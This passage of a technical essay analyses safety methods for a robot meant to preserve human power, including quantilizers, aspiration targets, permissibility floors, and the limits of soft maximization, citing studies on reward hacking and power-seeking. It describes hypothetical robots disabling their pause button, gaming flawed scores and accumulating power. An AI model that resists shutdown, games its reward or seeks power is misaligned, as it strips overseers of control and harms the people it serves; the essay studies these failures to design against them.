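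Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. The agent asks when the situation is unlike those it knows and otherwise relies on what it has learned from similar ones. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, even when some errors are irreversible, while the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero.

The guarantee depends on a mentor being available and on similar situations calling for similar actions. It also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If a situation takes ten numbers to describe, halving the bound on the average shortfall requires about four million times as many steps (own calculation from the bound).

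Heitzig and Potham's robot could also ask for help, if asking is one of its available actions. Suppose it faces two unlabelled actions, one leading to 6 bits and the other to none, and would lose 0.1 bits by asking a person which is which. With β_r = 5, it would guess only about once in 13 million times (own calculation) and otherwise ask. It asks this often because of the measure's aversion to uncertainty, and a full maximizer would ask every time.

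Where nobody is available to ask, the robot may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that at each step either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an action whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. An algorithm that always commits at first, to learn, can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best policy. If every situation is very different from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out when committing would earn more than abstaining.

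A robot can do much of its exploring in simulation, as Heitzig and Potham's did in the gridworld, where a disaster harms no one. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training did not cover. A simulation run on the robot's own world model also can't expose that model's errors, so the robot has to do some of its learning among real people. There, asking or abstaining is safer than drawing actions at random.

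## Quantilizers, target levels and constraints

Under the soft rule, a large enough overestimate of an action's score makes the robot almost certain to take that action. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, which limits how much any score, right or wrong, can raise an action's probability.

### The best part of ordinary conduct

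A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives every action a probability that reflects how ordinary or acceptably safe it is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. With long-term human power as the score, the robot would do the following:

1. Rank the available actions by estimated long-term power.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would push the total above q, keep only the part that fits.
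3. Draw an action from the part it kept, in proportion to the base probabilities.

The robot reproduces the base distribution when q = 1 and, as q approaches 0, always takes the best-ranked action that has any base probability.

Suppose a household robot can help someone with money in four ways. The table compares a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the soft rule with β_r = 5 (own calculations):

| Action | Estimated long-term power | Base probability | Quantilizer | Soft rule |
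|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the person's finances | 6 bits | 0.1% | 1% | 97% |
| Teach the person to budget | 5 bits | 6% | 60% | 3% |
| Pay a bill when asked | 4 bits | 44% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Do nothing | 3 bits | 49.9% | 0% | 0.003% |

If the scores are right, the quantilizer's caution lowers the average value of its choices to 4.6 bits, compared with 5.97 for the soft rule. But if the top score is wrong, and taking over the finances leaves the person helpless, the quantilizer makes that mistake one time in a hundred, while the soft rule makes it nearly every time.

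### The limit on harm

Let D(a) be the base probability of an action and π(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. For an action above the cut-off, π(a) is D(a)/q. For the action at the cut-off it is at most that, and for the rest it is 0. So for every action

π(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let H(a) be the harm an action does, which can be any number that is not negative. Multiplying both sides by H(a) and adding up over all actions gives

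sum of π(a) H(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) H(a)

The left side is the robot's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary conduct. Because the inequality holds for each action separately, this bound applies no matter which actions are harmful or how highly the robot ranked them, so nobody has to know what the harm is.

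If one in a million ordinary actions is disastrous in a way the measure of human power doesn't reflect, a robot with q = 0.01 has a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 of taking such an action each time it chooses. The chance is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%, and it is zero if none of them do.

The same proof shows that if any rule for choosing actions never picks an action more than t times as often as the base distribution does, its expected harm is at most t times the base level. No smaller multiple can be guaranteed, since all the harm might come from the action whose probability rose by the largest factor. Taylor also proved that, among rules that stay within a given t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t achieves the highest expected score. As the blog post *When to use quantilization* explains, the best approach within that limit is to take the top-ranked actions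 t times as often as the base distribution does and never take the others.

The soft rule has no fixed limit of this kind. If the base distribution is uniform over n actions, the largest ratio of the rule's probabilities to the base probabilities is n times the probability of its most likely action. This ratio approaches n when one action scores far above the rest. In the household example, multiplying the soft rule's weights by the base probabilities would cut the chance that the robot takes over the finances from 97% to 30%, which is still 300 times the base probability (own calculation).

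The soft rule is safer than a quantilizer when scoring errors are small, but riskier when they are large. Suppose the robot has 1,000 actions that are equally likely under the quantilizer's base distribution, and an error ranks one harmful action first while the others all score the same. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the harmful action 10% of the time, however far ahead the error puts it. Under the soft rule with β_r = 5, the chance is 3% if the error puts the action 1 bit ahead and 97% if it puts it 3 bits ahead (own calculations).

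The quantilizer also performs badly when most ordinary actions are bad and the robot knows it. If only one ordinary response in 200 would put out a fire, a robot with q = 0.01 chooses that response half the time. The soft rule would choose it nearly always, provided the fire would reduce people's power by several bits and the list of useless responses is not too long. MIRI says the quantilizer is weak in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

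### Harms that benefits used to offset

The proof requires harm to be non-negative, so it does not cover the loss of unmeasured benefits. Suppose half of ordinary actions strengthen people's influence over collective rules by 10 units and half weaken it by 10, so the average effect is zero. If the robot's measure omits that influence and happens to rank the weakening actions higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those, and people lose 10 units per choice (own calculation). The bound still holds, because the weakening actions contribute an average of 5 units of harm under the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double that. But a designer who looked only at the net effect of ordinary actions would have expected no loss.

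*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into the robot's score and a hidden part that the score omits, then works out which guarantees still hold. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some amount c, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though the guaranteed value falls by up to (1/q − 1) × c, or 99c at q = 0.01. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution guarantees anything. If it can be arbitrarily good but only bad up to a limit, either copying or full maximization gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

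Human power is probably one of the less favourable cases for quantilization, because much of what supports it is ordinary conduct that no formula includes, such as teaching one another, keeping promises and turning up to meetings. A quantilizer that ranked such actions low would not select them.

### Finding a base distribution for human power

The base distribution could be what a conscientious human operator would do with the robot's controls, or the past behaviour of a simpler robot that people trust. A base distribution that assigns all its probability to doing nothing would be useless, because a quantilizer can never take an action with zero base probability.

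A robot with a good predictive model of its operator could generate 100 actions the operator might take and choose the one with the highest score, so a designer would not need to write the distribution down. The robot can choose an action only if it is among the 100 samples, so it takes any given action at most 100 times as often as the operator would (own derivation). A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit.

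A base distribution based on human behavior also solves the soft rule's problem with long lists of actions. It gives dropping a cup the same small total probability, however many ways of dropping it the world model distinguishes. A uniform base distribution doesn't solve the problem, because its probabilities depend on how the designers list the actions.

Another problem with a uniform base is that it can still lead to power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, for most utility functions, a quantilizer with a uniform base is at least as likely to pick an outcome from a larger set as from a smaller one, if the larger set contains several copies of the smaller. This matters for power because more powerful agents generally have more outcomes open to them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves the same for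 Boltzmann rules, which include the soft rule. These results hold for most objectives and not necessarily for human power, but they give no reason to expect that randomness alone will keep a robot from accumulating power.

A quantilizer with a suitable base distribution would handle the pause button much better than the soft rule. If human operators would disable the button once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer based on their behavior with q = 0.01 disables it at most 10% of the time, however useful the robot's help is. Under the soft rule with β_r = 5, a robot whose help is worth 10 bits almost always disables it. But if the base distribution is uniform over the three button settings, any q up to a third makes the quantilizer a full maximizer (own calculations).

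MIRI makes a similar point about delegation. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if that step is very unlikely under the base distribution.

The greatest difficulty arises if ordinary conduct already disempowers people. Heitzig and Potham cite several works arguing that automated decision-making can do this gradually. Suppose one ordinary act of assistance in 20 removes one bit of somebody's real power that the measure does not capture, perhaps because a person stops practising a skill that their community relies on. The average harm is then 0.05 bits per ordinary act, and with q = 0.01 the bound is 100 times that, or 5 bits. No single act removes more than 1 bit, so the robot could choose a harmful act every time and stay within the bound (own calculation). Raising q lowers the multiple but brings the robot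 closer to ordinary conduct, and so to the same gradual loss.

Scale makes this worse. An official who decides 50 cases a day by a slightly unfair rule does limited damage, and colleagues who use other rules partly make up for it. A robot that samples from the same official's habits but decides 50 million cases a day may leave people with no other decision-maker to go to. Each decision is as ordinary as before, so comparing single decisions with the base distribution would not reveal the harm.

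### Many steps

If q = 0.01 and ordinary conduct causes a disaster once in a million choices, the bound on each choice allows up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 choices, compared with 1% for ordinary conduct (own calculation). The increase is larger if a harmful plan takes several steps.

Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which an operator takes 1% of the time. Ordinary conduct causes it once in a million attempts. A robot that quantilizes at each step with q = 0.1 can take each action up to 10% of the time, so it may cause the disaster as often as once in 1,000 attempts, a 1,000-fold increase. If the robot instead ranked complete three-step plans and quantilized once, the limit would be one in 100,000, a tenfold increase (own calculations). But it would then have to compare whole plans, including its responses to whatever might happen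 along the way.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, studies a more practical version for worlds with a finite number of states. It assumes that each state has its own penalty and that the total harm is the discounted sum of these penalties. If the robot spends at most t times as much discounted time in each state as the base policy does, its total harm is then at most t times the base level (own derivation). An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. A harm that depends on a sequence of events fits the assumption only if the state records the sequence.

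An early theoretical and experimental test came from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In some states of their model, the reward that the agent observes differs from the true one. Their agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. If a share ε of the states is corrupt and the threshold is 1 − √ε, the agent's average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

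1 − (1 − √ε)²

on a scale from 0 to 1. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly everything. The conditions are generous, because high rewards must be common, the agent must be able to stay wherever it likes and no state may be a trap. A robot that can permanently disempower someone does not live in such a world, and it should not visit every state once to find out.

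Everitt and colleagues also explain why softness over actions may not help. In one example, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A softmax agent almost always ends up in the corrupt state, however random it is, because so many actions lead there. An agent that samples states instead goes to each state half the time. This advantage depends on counting the corrupt state once, and would disappear if a designer split that state into many similar ones.

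Their experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were as follows. The last column gives what a fair draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would earn (own calculation):

| Goal tiles | Ordinary Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, three thresholds | Fair draw |
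|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers did much better than the other agents, but their results varied widely from run to run because each agent settles on one tile, which may be the wrong one. With a single goal tile, quantilizers at two of the three thresholds did far worse than a fair draw. The researchers defined a general version for worlds in which an agent cannot stay in one place, but its guarantee is much weaker and they considered it unsuitable for practical use.

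### Aiming at a level

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which Heitzig co-wrote and which was published before the papers on human power, describes a method without that preference. The designers set an "aspiration", a range in which the expected total of some quantity should fall. For example, they might instruct the agent to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The agent has nothing to maximize and can choose any way of keeping the expected total within the range.

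With one quantity, the algorithm works roughly like this:

1. For every state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach.
2. At each step, it picks a candidate action by any method the designers like.
3. If the candidate cannot meet the target, it finds a second action that misses on the other side and draws between the two, with odds that put the average back on target.
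4. Once it sees the outcome, it sets a new target for the rest of the task, such that the targets for all possible outcomes average to the old one.

Long-term power fits this scheme if ρ = 1, because the disempowerment score is then an expected sum over time. Suppose the target score is 0.25, or 2 bits. The candidate action can reach scores from 0.30 to 0.50, and another action from 0.10 to 0.20. The robot aims for 0.30 after the first action and 0.20 after the second, and takes each half the time, for an average of 0.25 (own calculation).

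The algorithm guarantees that the expected total falls in the target range if the world model is correct and the range includes a total the agent can achieve. A single outcome may still be far outside the range. For example, a score of 0.25 can mean 2 bits for certain, or a one-in-four chance of 0 bits and a three-in-four chance of very high power. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that reduce the variance.

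The example also shows a drawback of exact targets for human power. If a robot aims for exactly 2 bits and its candidate action would give people more, it has to mix in a worse action to bring the level down. Few people would want this. The designers could instead set a target range from 2 bits to the highest achievable level. The robot would then have no reason to limit people's power, but the target wouldn't prevent it from choosing the maximizing action.

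The agent uses further criteria to choose how to act within the range. Dima and colleagues propose measuring how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it tried or malfunctioned, and avoiding states where that figure is high. They also suggest staying close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching humans. They recommend a soft choice in which lower penalties make an action more likely. They advise against fully minimizing the penalties for the same reason that they avoid maximizing the main quantity.

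Keeping a policy close to a default policy resembles using a quantilizer's base distribution but gives weaker protection. Dima and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a rare action becomes far more likely. For example, a robot that follows the default policy except for taking a one-in-a-million action 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the default, adds only about 0.12 bits of divergence (own calculation).

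The method still involves some maximization, because the planner has to estimate the highest total that a full maximizer would achieve. Errors in the world model tend to make this estimate too high, so the robot may accept a target it cannot meet. This is less likely with a modest target than with one near the top of the range.

Targets can cover several quantities at once, including the probabilities of particular events at the end of a task. For example, designers could require that the chance of anyone ending up with less than 1 bit of power stays below one in a million. In a large population, that would protect individuals more directly than aggregate power does. Giving each person a separate limit would be practical only for small groups, because the computation at each step grows with up to the fourth power of the number of quantities.

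### A floor under human power

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper describes another use of their measure, as a limit on a robot that is pursuing something else. The robot assists its current user, for example through an assistance game, but may take only permissible actions. With ρ = 1, an action is permissible if its disempowerment score c satisfies

c ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ_r)

where P is today's aggregate power. The right side is the score of a future in which aggregate power stays at today's level forever.

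With P = 1, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the limit is 50. An action that permanently lowers aggregate power to 0 scores 100, so the robot is not allowed to take it. But the robot may temporarily leave people at 0 bits, for up to 40 steps, if they have 2 bits forever afterwards (own calculations).

The main risk is that no action qualifies. A flood may be about to lower everyone's power whatever the robot does. Today's level may be unusually high because people hold options that will soon expire. Even a birth can cause this, since adding a person lowers the aggregate. The robot then needs a fallback, and if that is to take the action with the highest estimated long-term power, the robot becomes a full maximizer in an emergency, when its world model is least likely to be reliable.

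The limit also follows the current level of P, so after the flood lowers P, the robot only has to preserve the lower level. Small errors can add up in the same way. If the robot repeatedly takes actions that it considers neutral but that each reduce people's power by 0.01 bits, people lose a full bit in 100 steps even though every action passes the test (own calculation). Heitzig and Potham mention requiring long-term power to stay above its starting level instead. That would stop the slow decline, but any unavoidable loss could make the requirement impossible to meet from then on.

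The right side of the formula also assumes an endless future, although the rest of Heitzig and Potham's framework deals with worlds that end. In a world with ten moments left, an action that lowers aggregate power by 3.4 bits in every one of them would still be allowed (own calculation). The designers would have to adjust the limit for the time remaining.

A robot that only has to reach a pass mark gains nothing by exceeding it, which is an advantage over giving it a score to maximize. But the robot may still maximize its user's wishes, and the action that serves them best may pass only by mistake. If one action in 1,000 is wrongly classed as permissible and also serves the user best, a maximizing assistant will take it every time. A quantilizer could limit how often this happens by ranking the permissible actions by their benefit to the user.

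### Planning for the robot's own failure

All of these rules assume that the robot keeps working as designed. Heitzig and Potham suggest dropping this assumption by adding breakdown and corruption to the world model. Both additions work with any choice rule, because they change the scores but not how the robot uses them to choose.

A broken-down robot does nothing, either for a while or permanently. Heitzig and Potham want the chance of a breakdown at each step to be higher than 1 − γ_r, so that a breakdown usually comes early enough to affect the robot's decisions.

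Suppose the robot can either do everything for people, which gives them 10 bits while it works and 0 after it breaks down, or teach them, which gives them 6 bits while it works and 5 afterwards. Without breakdowns, doing everything is better by 4 bits. With γ_r = 0.99, teaching becomes better once the chance of a permanent breakdown exceeds about 1 in 6,500 per step. At 1 in 50, teaching is better by 4.7 bits (own calculations). This is mainly because the measure gives more weight to the worst moments, so even a fairly unlikely breakdown makes the robot prepare people to manage without it.

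Heitzig and Potham propose a way to model corruption, in which the robot works against human power. They would count P as negative in corrupt states and reverse the sign of L when the robot passes from a sound state to a corrupt one.

This recipe needs a correction. With γ_r = 0.99, the formula adds up the equivalent of 100 moments, so steady power of P bits gives L = P − 6.6 in a sound future. In a corrupt future, the two sign changes give P + 6.6. A corrupt robot that leaves people with 0 bits therefore scores better than a sound one that leaves them with 10, and the hedge would have almost no effect. Multiplying the sum over time by 1 − γ_r removes the gap, but the reversed formula still gives most weight to the moments when people have the most power, which is the opposite of caution (own calculations).

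A simpler approach is to include in the world model what a corrupt robot would do and score the result by the usual formula. Suppose one person has 15 bits when the robot is running and 5 when it is paused, and pauses it 1% of the time for no good reason. Without a risk of corruption, the robot disables its pause button, as in the earlier examples with 10 bits of help.

Now suppose that a corrupt robot leaves the person with 0 bits forever unless the person can pause it, and that the person would pause it at once. The robot then prefers to enable the button if the chance of corruption is more than about 1 in 700,000 per step (own calculation). The designers would have to set the robot's estimate of that chance themselves, since a robot that estimated it from its own record might put it at zero. They would also have to build the button so that a corrupt robot could not disable it.

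## Whether softening helps when the measure is wrong

If the robot scores every action correctly, softness can only reduce human power. The case for softness therefore depends on errors in the scores, and some kinds of error don't support it.

### Errors that softness does not fix

Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and the robot's estimate of each is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ bits. A full maximizer picks the action with the largest error. A soft maximizer picks one that it overestimates, on average, by about

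β_r × ln 2 × σ²

bits. The average can never exceed this figure. It falls short once a few actions take much of the probability, and it levels off near the largest error in the set. The table gives the average overestimate in bits (own calculations):

| Standard deviation of the errors | β_r = 1 | β_r = 5 | Full maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 bits | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 bits | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
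| 1 bit | 0.69 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 bits | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.5 |

A robot with β_r = 5 avoids most of the overestimate when the errors are a quarter of a bit. When the errors are 1 bit, it behaves almost like a full maximizer, so a fixed β_r gives less protection as the errors grow.

Softening reduces the overestimate, which improves the forecast but not necessarily the choice. Suppose the 1,000 actions also differ in real value, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and the errors have the same standard deviation. Full maximization then picks an action whose real value is 2.3 bits above average, compared with about 2.1 bits for β_r = 5 and 0.7 bits for β_r = 1 (own calculations). The overestimate shrinks in the same proportion. When errors are equally large for all actions and unrelated to their real value, actions with higher estimates are better on average, so the robot does best to take the one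 with the highest estimate.

Softness also helps little when designers can limit the error of every estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that full maximization then loses at most twice that limit. For a soft maximizer, the guaranteed maximum loss is higher by up to log2(n)/β_r, the most that softness can lose with n actions. With errors of at most half a bit, 1,000 actions and β_r = 5, the maximum loss rises from 1 bit to about 3 bits (own calculation).

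### When the highest scores mislead

Softness improves the robot's choices if the actions with the highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them. The exact condition follows from the soft rule:

change in average real power per unit of β_r = ln 2 × Cov(real power, estimated power)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The robot computes it over the available actions, weighted by its current probability of taking each. If the covariance is negative, a softer robot would do better.

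Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for a language model that draws several answers and picks one by a soft rule. The covariance is zero at the best intermediate softness.

For an example, suppose the robot has 100 ordinary actions worth 2 bits and ten good ones worth 5 bits, and scores all of them correctly. It also has one action that it scores at 6 bits but that leaves people with none (own calculations):

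| β_r | Average estimated power | Average real power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.75 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Full maximization | 6 | 0 |

Some optimization helps here because the robot starts to favor the good actions before the bad one dominates its choices. Beyond a β_r of about 1.75, estimated power keeps rising while real power falls, so a designer who saw only the estimates would keep increasing β_r. Demski and Garrabrant raise this worry about quantilizers, which have a setting that designers can adjust and that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

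The averages in the table weight all bits equally, but Heitzig and Potham's measure gives bad outcomes more weight. Scoring the real results with their disempowerment score lowers the best β_r to about 0.9, and the gain over choosing at random is only 0.1 bits (own calculation), so a cautious designer would have almost no reason to optimize in this example.

Sometimes no optimization at all is best. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where the robot gives its top score to a collision. Choosing at random among the four settings gives an average human value of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their soft optimizer, which works like the soft rule but on raw values, lowers the average to 0.47 at an optimizing power of 2 and to 0.26 at 10 (own calculations). Their theorems about catastrophe apply as optimizing power grows without bound, so they support limiting optimization but don't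 show that any particular limit is both safe and useful.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function. The soft rule's weights grow exponentially with estimated bits, so heavy-tailed errors eventually make it fail at every β_r above zero.

Suppose the chance of overestimating an action by more than x bits is 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. Among 1,000 equally good actions, the largest overestimate is then typically about 10 bits and the second largest about 7.9. The probability of choosing the most overestimated action is 99.9% at β_r = 5 and about 22% at β_r = 1. With a million actions, it is more than 99.99% even at β_r = 1. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the probability for a million actions at β_r = 1 would be only about 0.002%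 (own calculations).

Measuring power in bits gives some protection against errors, because overestimating the number of attainable goals by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 10 bits. This protection weakens if the robot estimates the raw disempowerment score c and noise can push an estimate close to zero. The chance of overestimating power by more than x bits then roughly halves with each additional bit. At any β_r above 1, an action's weight grows faster with the size of the overestimate than the chance of such an overestimate falls, even though this tail is not heavy in the strict sense. In a large set of actions at β_r = 5, the most overestimated action gets more than 80% of the probability on average (own derivation).

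A β_r below 1 would avoid this, but designers need a value above 1 so that catastrophes the robot recognizes don't dominate its expected score. They would therefore have to correct the estimates, for example by setting a minimum for the estimated score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy tails in language models trained with human feedback. Such a model learns to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base model. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is the soft rule with a base distribution, which makes each answer's probability proportional to its base probability times an exponential function of its score. Theorems about the penalty are therefore relevant to softness too.

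One theorem shows that if the scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, some behaviour can reach any average score with almost no divergence from the base model, by very rarely producing extremely high-scoring answers. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, and real value has no such tail, this behaviour can be no more useful than the base model's. A second theorem covers random choice among answers that score above a threshold, which is close to quantilizing. If the error is independent of real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average real value to the base model's level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, which has no upper limit, stronger optimization keeps increasing the average real value.

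Kwa and colleagues then used actual reward models to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results mostly fit light tails. They did not search all possible strings, and they caution that future reward models may differ.

Light tails alone are not enough, because in practice errors are probably not independent of real value. In one of the paper's examples, errors are light-tailed and zero on average. Options with real values between −1 and 1 have noisy scores, while all other options are scored exactly. Strong selection then picks middling options with large errors, and the real value of the choice only approaches 1 as the score threshold rises (own calculation; the paper gives 0). A robot would be in this position if it had accurate estimates for the best ways of empowering people but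 only vague estimates for many mediocre ones.

### Tests on language models and robots

No published experiment has compared soft and full maximization of human power when the scores are wrong. The nearest evidence comes from systems with other objectives, such as answer quality or task completion.

Khalaf and colleagues compared soft selection with best-of-n, in which a model draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In one test they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and changed the scores so that, among the top-scoring answers only, a higher score meant a worse answer. When this affected the top 5% of answers, soft selection with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

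They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward, and in some runs they made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When best-of-n first improved and then declined as n grew, tuning the softness kept performance at its peak. The best setting was not to optimize at all when the small model was at odds with the larger one throughout.

That method of finding the right softness requires samples of the true reward, or at least a more accurate measure of it. A language-model developer can pay for a slower, more accurate evaluation of a few thousand answers, but designers of a robot that preserves human power have no better measure to check against, and some losses of power take years to show.

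Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they give a score. These beat simpler reward models on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model optimizes against them.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the soft rule in a physical task. A robot-control model proposed 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers gave the simulator one of three faults: 10 centimetres of noise in predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, for 600 simulated episodes per setting. Without any selection, the robot finished 43.8%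 of episodes safely.

| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft choice | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The soft results come from different settings, with softness parameters of 16, 8 and 2 after rescaling the scores. The softest setting tested, 0.5, lost most of the benefit of selection under the two arm faults. The paper calls the remedy modest. A gain of 4.4 percentage points is only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent (own calculation), and picking the best of four settings by their results tends to overstate the gain (the optimizer's curse).

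With a faultless simulator, always choosing the highest score achieved 49.8% safe completion, a lower rate than soft selection achieved with either arm fault. The difference may be due to chance, or the score may be an imperfect guide because it covers only the next five control steps.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule like the floor under human power. The robot considers only movements it predicts to be safe and takes the one that makes the most progress. With noisy positions, it chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. A filter that relies on the same faulty predictions as the search lets more mistakes through as the search widens.

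### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

The soft rule treats every listed action as an equally good starting point. Other methods start from behaviour that people already accept, and how they measure distance from that behaviour matters.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained systems on flawed objectives in five settings. In one, a traffic simulation, a few automated cars were trained to keep average speed high. They learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

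The researchers compared penalties on two kinds of change. One kind applies to a system's actions in each situation, as in ordinary language-model training. The other applies to how often it ends up in each situation and what it does there. The table shows the true objective, where higher is better, with scores for traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Setting | Reference behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
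|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

The first penalty in the table uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the second uses chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when the system does things that are very rare in the reference behaviour. For the language model, the two kinds of change coincide, so the penalties in that row differ only in the type of divergence. Each figure uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true objective, so the results show that a good strength exists but not how to find it when the true objective is unknown.

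The glucose simulation shows why limiting each action may not be enough. The flawed objective counted the cost of insulin, so the system gave slightly less each time. No single dose looked unusual, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A robot that did slightly too much for people could wear down their skills just as gradually, and softness at each step would not prevent it.

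Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the flawed score and the true one under the reference behaviour, and χ² the chi-squared divergence from that behaviour. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

This gives a rough way to choose β_r. Suppose the robot makes a single choice, multiplying the reference probabilities by the soft rule's weights, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 bit. If r is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is largest near β_r = 1.5, where it is about half a standard deviation, and it disappears when β_r is above about 2.4. If the standard deviation is only 0.3 bits, β_r = 5 is close to the best value (own calculations). No single β_r suits every decision, and the designers would need to know how closely the scores correlate with real human power, which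 nobody has measured.

The reference behaviour can also introduce error. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a system that is penalized for departing from a learned imitation of trusted people. In a new situation, a good imitator gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. An optimizer can then choose these actions with little penalty. They prove that after any simply described event that has never happened before, some nearly reward-maximizing behaviour stays within a small divergence of the imitator, however safe the people were. More training data helps only extremely slowly. When they trained a language model with this kind of penalty, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

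Quantilizers have the same weakness, because they bound harm only relative to the base distribution. Suppose a human operator would never disable an alarm, but an imitator gives that action a 1% chance in an unfamiliar emergency. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then disable the alarm every time (own calculation). Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They show that this would solve the problem in theory, but an exact version would require too much computation.

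### Whether softness prevents power-seeking

A robot might also gain power for itself by mistake, and soft maximization offers little protection against that. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, explains why with the video game *Pac-Man*. Suppose the game can end in three ways: the player dies at once, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. Two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

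The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six orders. In four of them, death is not the best outcome, and a full maximizer stays alive. A Boltzmann soft chooser stays alive with a probability of at least 99.3% in those four orders, and dies with that probability in the other two. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reorderings of the values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected values, even one that minimizes value.

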